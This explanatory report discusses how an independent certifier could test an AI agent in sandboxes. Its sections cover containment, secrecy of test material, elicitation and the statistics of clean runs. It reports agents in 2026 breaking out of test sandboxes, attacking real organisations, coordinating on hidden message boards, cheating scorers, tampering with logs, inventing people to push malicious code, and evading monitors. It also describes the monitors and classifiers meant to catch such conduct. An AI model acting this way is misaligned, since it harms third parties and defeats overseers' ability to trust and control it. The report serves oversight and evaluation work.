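To test whether the agent uses passwords that nobody gave it, the certifier might write a scenario in which the agent has to install a security update. The supplier's download page requires a login that the agent doesn't have, and a hidden comment on another page contains an administrator's password.

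To set up the run, the certifier starts several fresh virtual machines (simulated computers) from a saved image. It then loads the agent, checks that the agent's fingerprint matches the one in the application, and starts the imitation websites and email service. Researchers already build environments like this. Singh and colleagues cite WebArena, which supplies self-hosted web applications, and ToolSandbox, whose simulated tools keep track of what the agent has changed. Without that tracking, the environment might become inconsistent, with an old password still working after the agent had replaced it.

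Before the agent starts, an engineer tries to reach the real internet from inside the sandbox. Another engineer confirms that the task can be done properly, by asking for a login and waiting for it. The hidden password is a "canary", a fake credential that opens nothing real and sets off an alarm when anyone uses it.

The agent then receives the instruction a customer would give. It reads the update notice, opens the download page and finds that it can't log in. It might ask for access, report that it is stuck, or find the password and use it. A script answers emails as the supplier's support staff. The monitors record every command, reply and login, along with the agent's written reasoning.

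If the agent uses the password, the certifier can let the run continue because the account is fake. This is one of the main advantages of a sealed environment. Evaluators can then see whether the agent admits what it did, looks for more passwords or deletes the record of its login. If it starts attacking the sandbox boundary, they should stop the run at once, because success would give it access to real systems.

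A program scores the run using the imitation website's login records, not the agent's own report. It scores installing the update and staying within limits separately because, as Singh and colleagues warn, success at a task can hide unauthorised use of files, credentials or services. A person reads the log when the program can't decide, for example if the agent typed in the password but never submitted it.

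Finally, the evaluators copy the logs to storage that the agent never had access to, cancel the credentials and destroy the machines. They keep the exact versions of the imitation websites, because nobody could repeat the run without them. They also remove anything the agent left behind, such as a new account or a note, because the runs would no longer be independent if the next agent found it.

### Why the test material stays secret

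Singh and colleagues list a model's familiarity with the test among the main unsolved problems of sandbox evidence. They suggest changing the scenarios regularly and comparing the model's scores on public and private tasks. If it does much better on the public ones, it has probably seen them before.

In July, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) to address this problem. AITE is a "sequestered" testbed in which models work on data that their developers have never had. An organisation contributes an unpublished dataset and a task. Developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, the agency protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a government category for material that is sensitive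 but not classified.

AITE is still small. It opened with three tests, on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos, and had results from a single model. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests over four phases. The agency warns against expecting similar scores on new data and tasks, and states that its reports do not endorse any product. AITE is therefore a good template for secret testing but not for certification. NIST also has an easier job than the invented agent's certifier would, because it mainly has to keep its data away from developers, while the certifier would also have to keep the agent away from everyone else.

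A test is harder to keep secret when the model runs on its developer's servers, because every test page passes through them. The certifier then needs either a copy of the model on its own machines, or a contract that forbids the developer from storing the test traffic or training on it and a way to check that the developer complies.

An agent with internet access can also break the test's secrecy. In OpenAI's tests that summer, agents found the published paper and code for the evaluation they were taking and used them to work out how to cheat.

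### Fidelity against containment

A sealed sandbox protects outsiders, but it limits the agent to what the testers have built. A certifier could relax the boundary in steps, first giving the agent saved copies of real web pages, then read access to a short list of live sites, then test accounts on real services, and finally the open internet with a person watching. Each step would bring the test closer to the work the agent would be certified to do, but would also give the agent more opportunities to cause damage. Similarly, Singh and colleagues write that combining test environments can fill a gap in the evidence but also create a new route for commands or data to cross the boundary.

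Real websites change during a task, and real people answer emails in ways no script predicts. A model may also recognise an imitation, and may behave differently if it knows it is being tested. Cutting off the sandbox from the outside doesn't prevent this. In April, AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

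How much realism a test needs depends on what it measures. AISI's cyber evaluations measure the most a model can do. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that testers gave agents the open internet because a capable human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' filters so that refusals would not hide the models' abilities. Both choices were common practice, but together they let an agent use its full ability on the open internet with few restraints, which is about the worst combination for containment.

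The developer of the invented agent wants permission for it to use the open internet, so a test without that access leaves out the main subject of the application.

### The containment failures of 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest known containment failure. The company was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent attacks a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and, between 10 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and staff messaging credentials. By 19 July they also had administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

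Three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which both study risks from advanced AI, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The agents therefore threatened the test's own evidence as well as Hugging Face.

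OpenAI traced much of this to tasks that the agents could not solve and would not abandon. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the right code by cheating, but they had read the public version of the scoring program and believed that the scorer would also check their method. OpenAI's internal version didn't check the method, so the agents' continued attack on Hugging Face gained them no extra points.

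Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but carried on. Another paused over the same concern, and a fellow agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from one another. This is a problem for a certifier that tests agents one at a time, because an agent that shows restraint alone may show less in a group.

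The monitoring also failed, partly for human reasons. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant these findings were. They fixed the faults they knew about and restarted the tests, and the agents soon regained access. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An alert led OpenAI to investigate three days later, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents the day after that.

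The main cause was an internal OpenAI research model, never meant for release, that was running with reduced safeguards. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how OpenAI's products behave in ordinary use, but much stronger evidence about test environments, because a certifier would also have to run unreleased models with their safeguards off.

Other failures were simpler. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models accessed the internet and other systems during security evaluations. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the company blamed a misconfigured environment run by an outside firm, which Willison (2026) identifies as Irregular. OpenAI had a similar problem in a test by the same firm. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that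 testers told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, which GPT-5.6 Sol attacked. OpenAI says the model took the website for part of the simulation.

If that is right, Sol did what the testers had asked, but to the wrong target. The case shows poor quality control, but it provides little evidence about whether the model tends to exceed its instructions. It also shows a risk of relying on a few specialist testers, since one firm's mistakes affected two of the largest developers.

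AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they did not need to escape. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

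Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not fully separate, so one agent's behaviour may have influenced several results, and the rates are less reliable than they look. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity by one Mythos agent, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left online. OpenAI says that Sol also reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in public.

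AISI found several causes. Errors in some of the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, although other agents overstepped even when their instructions were correct. Nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet or forbidden them to deceive people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. AISI also can't yet say how far the agents believed they were acting in a fictional test. General security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, and staff ended every run within an hour.

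There may well have been more incidents than the public knows about. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, describes how the agents used the site as a message board and notes that the events closely resembled those that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers had reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, which other sites might not have kept.

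### The repairs and their costs

While rebuilding its environments, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also paused work in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported on 26 August that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restored some of the work with stronger isolation, tighter limits on network access and fewer shared services for agents to exploit.

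OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

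Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. While building it, Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August the evaluations had resumed, and the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

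AISI announced three changes in its incident report:

- Staff must justify internet access for each evaluation, and the cyber tests get the fine-grained network controls that its other evaluations already had.
- Monitors watch each evaluation as it runs, and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- Designers assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, limit the possible damage in advance, and check that the intended solution works.

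On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. By 12 October it was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to a minister quoted in The Indian Express (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

Anthropic's approach would work better than OpenAI's against a fast attack, because an agent can do a lot in half an hour. But it depends on the classifier recognising the attack, and false alarms would end harmless runs. A certifier could use both, with automatic blocks at the boundary and slower review of everything inside it.

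### What the repairs give up, and whether a certifier could match them

Limiting an agent's internet access may lead evaluators to underestimate what the model can do, since a human attacker could download a tool that the agent can't get. Evaluators can partly make up for this by stocking the sandbox with common tools, but people are harder to replace. AISI had never before observed an agent aiming social engineering at real people, and it discovered this behaviour only because the agent could reach them. To see it in a sealed sandbox, designers would have had to think of including a simulated open-source maintainer for the agent to deceive.

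Once evaluators know about a behaviour, however, they can imitate the conditions that lead to it. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks spread malicious code through software that others rely on, but nobody outside the simulations was at risk. So a sealed test can reveal this kind of misconduct, although it is less likely to reveal something its designers never imagined.

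A monitor that ends the run at the first suspicious command also prevents the certifier from learning whether the agent would have stopped by itself or hidden its tracks. It would be better to end the run automatically only when the agent attacks the real boundary, and to let misconduct against imitation targets continue.

If the certifier removes every task that has no solution, it might lose some of the most informative tests, because the OpenAI and AISI agents misbehaved most when they were stuck. Agents on the open internet will get stuck often. The certifier should therefore include some impossible tasks, in a sealed environment, and tell the agent that it may give up and report the problem. If the agent starts looking for other people's passwords instead, it isn't ready to work alone.

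A small independent certifier probably couldn't contain tests as well as the developers now hope to. The price that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a whole audit at their lowest assurance level would cover little of the engineering that OpenAI and Anthropic needed. OpenAI's monitor also reads the model's internal activity, so a certifier that reaches the model through an outside interface would need the developer's help to run a similar one.

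Testing inside the developer's own secure environment would solve some of this, but the certifier would have to rely on the applicant for the boundary, the monitors and perhaps the logs. A public facility shared by several certifiers seems preferable. It could spread the cost and keep the test material secret, as NIST does, and outside specialists could try to break out of it before anyone tested an agent there. AISI has published SandboxEscapeBench, which covers part of that work by measuring whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. A shared facility would still be a single point of failure, as Irregular was, and would need independent inspection.

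The invented agent's certifier could use a facility like this for every test run without safeguards. For the other tests, it might add a few runs on real services, with the owners' consent and every safeguard on. The safest way to do those runs would be to hold each consequential action until a person approved it, but that is the safeguard the developer is asking to remove.

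## What a test can show about capabilities and safeguards

Some sandbox results, such as a successful break-in, are hard to dispute. The certifier learns something definite about a new version if it breaks in twice as often as the old one under the same conditions, or about a filter if it halves the number of leaked passwords. Every recorded failure also gives the developer something to fix.

Runs in which nothing bad happens are harder to interpret. The agent may lack the skill to break in, or the testers may have given up before finding how to make it succeed.

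### AISI's simulated networks

Some of the clearest demonstrations of capability come from AISI. Many of its cyber tests are "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. These test one skill at a time, while a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, or "cyber range". Taking it over requires 32 steps, beginning with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours.

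AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete attack, in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed on Cooling Tower, but it had got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so AISI had warned that the failure didn't show it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

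AISI acknowledges that the network in The Last Ones has no active defenders and lacks defensive tools that real companies often have. A model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, and it starts with access to the network. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

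AISI expected undefended ranges to become too easy to distinguish between the best models, so it built a harder one called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as a fictional research company's network with three separate sections, a dedicated machine for administrators and automated protection on its computers. AISI deliberately did not build a route through the network for models to find. The model starts without a login and has to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password.

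On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved a cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

This result is much stronger than April's, but it has limits. The network had no security team responding to intruders, and AISI had turned off a Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they started from a better position than AISI intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can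 reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. The runs do show that both models can take over a network like this one from the starting position they had.

### Comparing two versions

Even an artificial test can usefully compare two versions of a model if both face the same conditions. Irregular, the firm whose misconfigured environment contributed to the summer's containment failures, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra solved 86 of them and Sol 34. Both totals depend heavily on which challenges Irregular chose, but the models faced the same ones, so the gap between the scores is better evidence than either score alone. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra did better on easy, medium and hard challenges,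 though neither model solved any in the "Elite" category.

The comparison has to be between exact versions, because one product name can cover several. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, attributes part of a dispute over Mythos Preview to this problem. Some people argued that the model was hardly better than GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, which was about right for an early version, but the version Anthropic gave to outside partners was much stronger.

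A test can also favour one system over another even when both take it under identical conditions. OpenAI measures how well its models refuse harmful requests partly with attack prompts that it generated by attacking older models. The system card acknowledges that the older models were bound to do worse on these prompts. An agent's first version would be at the same disadvantage if the certifier wrote all its scenarios from that version's failures. The second version might then pass because it had different weaknesses. The certifier should therefore also write some scenarios without reference to either version.

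### The Astra simulation and its missing classifiers

AISI built a simulation to see whether GPT-6 Astra would act like the agents that had attacked real targets during AISI's own tests in July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented people to deceive software developers, posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to simulated open-source projects.

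The test had no connection to the internet. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts, and Astra then proposed the unauthorised attack. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked for permission. AISI later rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

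The reply makes some of the runs ambiguous, because a person who asks permission and is told "use your judgement" has some excuse for going ahead. The attacks that followed the clearer instructions are better evidence of a fault in the model. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently as a result.

AISI had also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that OpenAI built to block this kind of activity. The 29.2% therefore describes a configuration that ordinary customers don't get. Suppose the classifiers would have stopped a fraction *b* of the attacks. The rate for the released product in the same scenarios would then be

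29.2% × (1 − *b*),

which comes to about 2.9% if they stop nine attacks in ten and 0.3% if they stop 99 in 100. AISI's figure can't tell the certifier which is closer. Even this sum assumes that a blocked model gives up, when it might try another route. AISI also designed the scenarios to provoke the behaviour, so none of these percentages estimates how often customers would see it.

The result is still useful for judging the released product because it indicates how much its safety depends on the classifiers. If they fail, or if someone steals the model and removes them, it will sometimes attack strangers' software to finish a task. On this evidence, a certifier could reasonably refuse to approve Astra without its classifiers. To decide whether to approve it with them, the certifier would need to rerun the tests with the classifiers on.

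OpenAI's system card describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, which seems to contradict AISI. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged Astra roughly half as often as Sol for serious misaligned behaviour. The two findings could both be correct, because Astra may behave better than Sol in ordinary coding work but worse when it is stuck on a cyberattack. Astra is also more capable, so it may complete attacks that Sol would start but fail to finish. The certifier has to judge which set of conditions is closer to the work the agent will do.

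### Measuring what a safeguard adds

A certifier can measure a safeguard's effect by running the test with it on and off. Suppose the invented agent sends a password to a stranger in 40 of 200 runs without the filter and in 4 of 200 with it. The filter has then cut leaks by 90% in those scenarios. If the agent leaked nothing in either set of runs, the certifier would learn that the agent behaved well, but not whether the filter works.

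The certifier can also test a safeguard by ordering the agent to defeat it. OpenAI told Astra to complete a real coding task while secretly carrying out sabotage, such as turning off a monitor, and checked whether various monitoring systems noticed. Astra was considerably better than Sol at evading monitors that could read only its written reasoning, but it almost never got past a sensitive monitor that could also see everything it did. However, the system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority, which is the level that alerts the security team. These results identify which part of the safeguard needs work, but they don't show how often Astra would attempt sabotage without an order.

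Attackers adapt, so the time it takes to defeat a safeguard can be more informative than the percentage of attacks it blocks. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, reports how long AISI's specialists needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. The specialists still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. A certifier could therefore claim that the newer safeguards make an attack take longer, but not that they prevent it.

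Test runs are most practical when they give engineers a fault to fix. OpenAI gave Astra 22 challenges based on software like that in its internal systems, and the model broke through 10, compared with one for Sol. OpenAI wanted to know where to strengthen its first layer of defence, and the ten successful attacks were more useful for that than a good score would have been. After a repair, the developer should rerun the failed scenario along with new variations on it.

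### Elicitation and lower bounds

Suppose the certifier wants to know whether the invented agent could take over a supplier's network if criminals hijacked it. It tells the agent to try, and the agent gives up after ten minutes. To find out whether that was the agent's limit, the certifier has to do the work known as elicitation:

1. Obtain a version that won't refuse, with its written reasoning visible. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the raw reasoning and what it calls a "railfree" version.
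2. Explain the task clearly and confirm that it has a solution.
3. Supply suitable tools and a good "scaffold", the software that passes results back to the model and lets it keep acting. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its own.
4. Raise the limits on tokens, time and attempts until the score stops improving.
5. Read the logs of failed runs. If a tool crashed or the agent misread an instruction, correct the problem and run the test again.
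6. If the possible harm is serious enough, train the model further on similar tasks and repeat the test.

Let *s*(*e*) be the agent's success rate when evaluators use method *e*, which includes the prompt, tools, budget and any extra training. Its capability *C* is the highest success rate that any method could produce. Evaluators try only some methods, and the best score they get is *M*. Leaving chance aside,

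*M* ≤ *C*.

The measured score is a lower bound on the system's capability. A score of 60% shows that the system can do at least 60% of the tasks, but a score of zero doesn't show that it can do none of them, because a method the testers didn't try might work. The bound also holds only if the successes are genuine. An agent that finds the answer in a badly hidden file hasn't shown that it can do the task.

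The gap between *M* and *C* can be large. AISI normally limits each task in its smaller cyber tests to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth every time. On The Last Ones, models were still improving at 100 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so a 2.5 million limit would have stopped it after about 3% of them, and AISI would have recorded a failure. AISI also found in the summer of 2026 that raising limits on computing power changes how fast the most advanced models appear to improve.

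Test results also depend on the tools and time a model is given. Irregular saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own specialists then had the model attack a widely used web browser and an operating system, with web access and up to 64 copies of the model helping. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke the hardened operating system within 12 hours. The two evaluators used different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened", so the extra tools and time may not explain the whole difference. But a certifier who had seen only Irregular's result would have badly underestimated the model.

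There is less evidence about fine-tuning, in which a user trains a model further. In October 2026, AISI examined protein-design models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. This worked as a safeguard, but AISI concluded that it might not survive fine-tuning. A certifier that tests such a model as supplied may therefore miss an ability that a buyer could restore.

### METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

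A test's result can depend on how evaluators score the runs. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a full day, and records how consistently it finishes each one.

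GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
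| Not at all: it discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; far outside the reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same evaluation. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement.

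How a test should score cheating depends on what the result is meant to show. If a customer wants to know how much honest work the model can do, cheating should count as failure. But that rule may hide ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task properly too. If the certifier is worried about break-ins, extracting hidden source code is a relevant skill. When deciding whether to promote the invented agent, the certifier should also record cheating as a breach of the rules, however it affects the capability score.

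A certifier that chose how to treat cheating after seeing these results could make Sol look modest or extraordinary. The certifier should therefore fix that rule, along with its other criteria, before the first run. The test plan should also require the certifier to publish the result under other reasonable rules. METR did this, so readers can see how uninformative the headline number would have been on its own. The problem extends beyond Sol and METR. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

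### Why refusal has firmer support than approval

The certifier can refuse the invented agent its new level after one verified run in which the agent does something forbidden. Granting the level is harder, because the certifier must establish that the agent won't do such things in any situation it is likely to meet, and no set of runs can include all of those situations. The same imbalance arises where approval depends on the agent being unable to do something, because tests set only a lower bound on its capabilities. A successful attack proves that the agent can carry it out, but a failed one may only show that the testers ran out of time or ideas.

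OpenAI's decisions about Astra follow this pattern. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability partly because it had built working attacks on the browser and the operating system. A few successes were enough to justify much heavier safeguards. However, OpenAI revised its system card on 9 September to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

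A certifier can still be wrong to refuse a level. If a model had been refused because it broke into Zero Energy from outside, the developer could fairly object that the faulty router had helped it get in. One bad run also shows only that a failure can happen, not how often. The agent might misuse a password once in 100,000 tasks, which is less often than the staff who now supervise it do. Under the criteria suggested earlier for the invented agent, a single unauthorised login means refusal, but that rule depends on a decision about how much risk is acceptable as well as on the test result.

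The imbalance reverses for abilities the certifier wants the agent to have. If the level requires the agent to complete 80% of ordinary maintenance tasks, reaching that score is direct evidence for approval, but a low score might result from a poor scaffold. The certifier can therefore confirm the agent's competence fairly directly, but the agent's restraint remains much harder to establish.

### Effort standards and safety margins

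Defenders of test-based approval have a good reply. Engineers can't test a bridge under every possible load either, so they follow a standard method and build in a margin. A certifier could do likewise. An effort standard would specify the tools, budget, access and specialist time that evaluators must use before they may report that an agent can't do something. AISI published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments in 2025. The certifier would then approve the agent only if

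*M* + *m* < *T*,

where *T* is the level of capability that would be dangerous and *m* is a margin for whatever the evaluators missed.

This can work when a model's capabilities are well below a dangerous level. In an earlier evaluation, METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. If automating AI research requires projects that last for weeks, even the top of that range is far too short. METR also relied on its earlier work on similar models and on the absence of risky changes to the design or training.

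The method nearly failed with GPT-5.6 Sol, because a margin is of little use when the estimate could be 5 hours or 11,400. METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be sound, though the sandbox runs contributed little to it.

Choosing *m* is hard even with a clean measurement. It has to be at least as large as the gap between *M* and *C*, and evaluators can learn about that gap only by trying harder. A partial solution is to plot the score against the budget and refuse to certify inability while the curve is still rising. Under that rule, AISI could not have certified that the April version of Mythos Preview was incapable of any task on its ranges. A flat curve would be better evidence, but it would suggest only that a larger budget wouldn't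 raise the score, and a new tool still could.

Pass-or-fail scores also give little warning. Sol never completed Zero Energy, but its successor GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. An approval of Sol wouldn't have carried over to Astra if the certificate named the exact version. But the episode shows that even specialists can badly misjudge how close models are to a danger threshold. Counting completed steps, as AISI does on The Last Ones, is more informative. Opus 4.6 completed half of the attack on average, a clear sign that full completion might not be far off.

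Margins help least with propensity, which is what the invented agent's application mainly depends on. If an agent ignored every password it found, the certifier can't measure how close it is to being an agent that would use them. The nearest equivalent to a margin is to test the agent under more pressure than it should meet in use, with ten dead ends instead of two, an impatient customer and a deadline. If it still stops and asks for a login, the certifier has better grounds for trusting it with ordinary tasks. But this covers only the kinds of pressure that the certifier thinks of. After the Astra simulation, AISI said that detecting failures no earlier model had shown was an urgent and open technical question.

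An effort standard would still be useful, because it would stop a developer from passing with a low-effort test. For a highly capable agent, though, the certifier may do better to assume that the agent could break into a supplier's network, and to spend the money on testing whether it tries and whether the safeguards stop it.

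## What a given number of test runs can prove

Suppose the invented agent completes 3,000 sandbox runs and never logs in to an account its task did not authorise. It has met the certifier's strictest criterion. But an agent that makes an unauthorised login once in 10,000 tasks would also have about a three in four chance of completing 3,000 runs without one. Any number of clean runs can only let the certifier put an upper limit on the failure rate, not conclude that it is zero.

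### The limit that a clean record sets

Let *p* be the chance that the agent fails on any one run, and assume for now that the runs are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The agent gets through one run cleanly with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* runs with probability

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit:

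*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The approximation is good once *n* is above about 30.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, at a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

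So if customers give the agent a million tasks a day, its 3,000 clean runs are compatible with about 1,000 unauthorised logins a day. The true number may be much smaller, but the test can't show that. To lower the limit to one in a million, the certifier needs about 3 million clean runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest cyber range cost $168, and 3 million runs at that price would cost about $500 million. A maintenance task should be far cheaper to run, but even at a dollar each, 3 million runs would cost three times the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues gave for an AAL-2 audit.

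Whether a 0.1% failure rate is good enough depends on the harm. It might be acceptable for failures that a supplier's own security would block, but hardly for failures that expose customers' data.

### Scores from small samples

The early version of Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per version are too few to show that the later version was better. The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for the early version and from about 26% to 88% for the later one, so both versions could have had the same true success rate, such as 45%.

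Two versions can differ in quality even if their intervals overlap, so it is better to calculate directly how often chance alone would produce the gap. If nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, the two versions would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time. If one version succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts and the other in 60 of 100, the intervals would be 21% to 40% and 50% to 70%, and chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap.

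Pass marks have the same problem. One criterion requires the invented agent to stop and report a missing credential in at least 95% of scenarios. If it does so in 190 out of 200, it passes, but its true rate could be from about 91% to 98%. A certifier that wants 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 95% would have to require 196 out of 200.

### Repeated attempts

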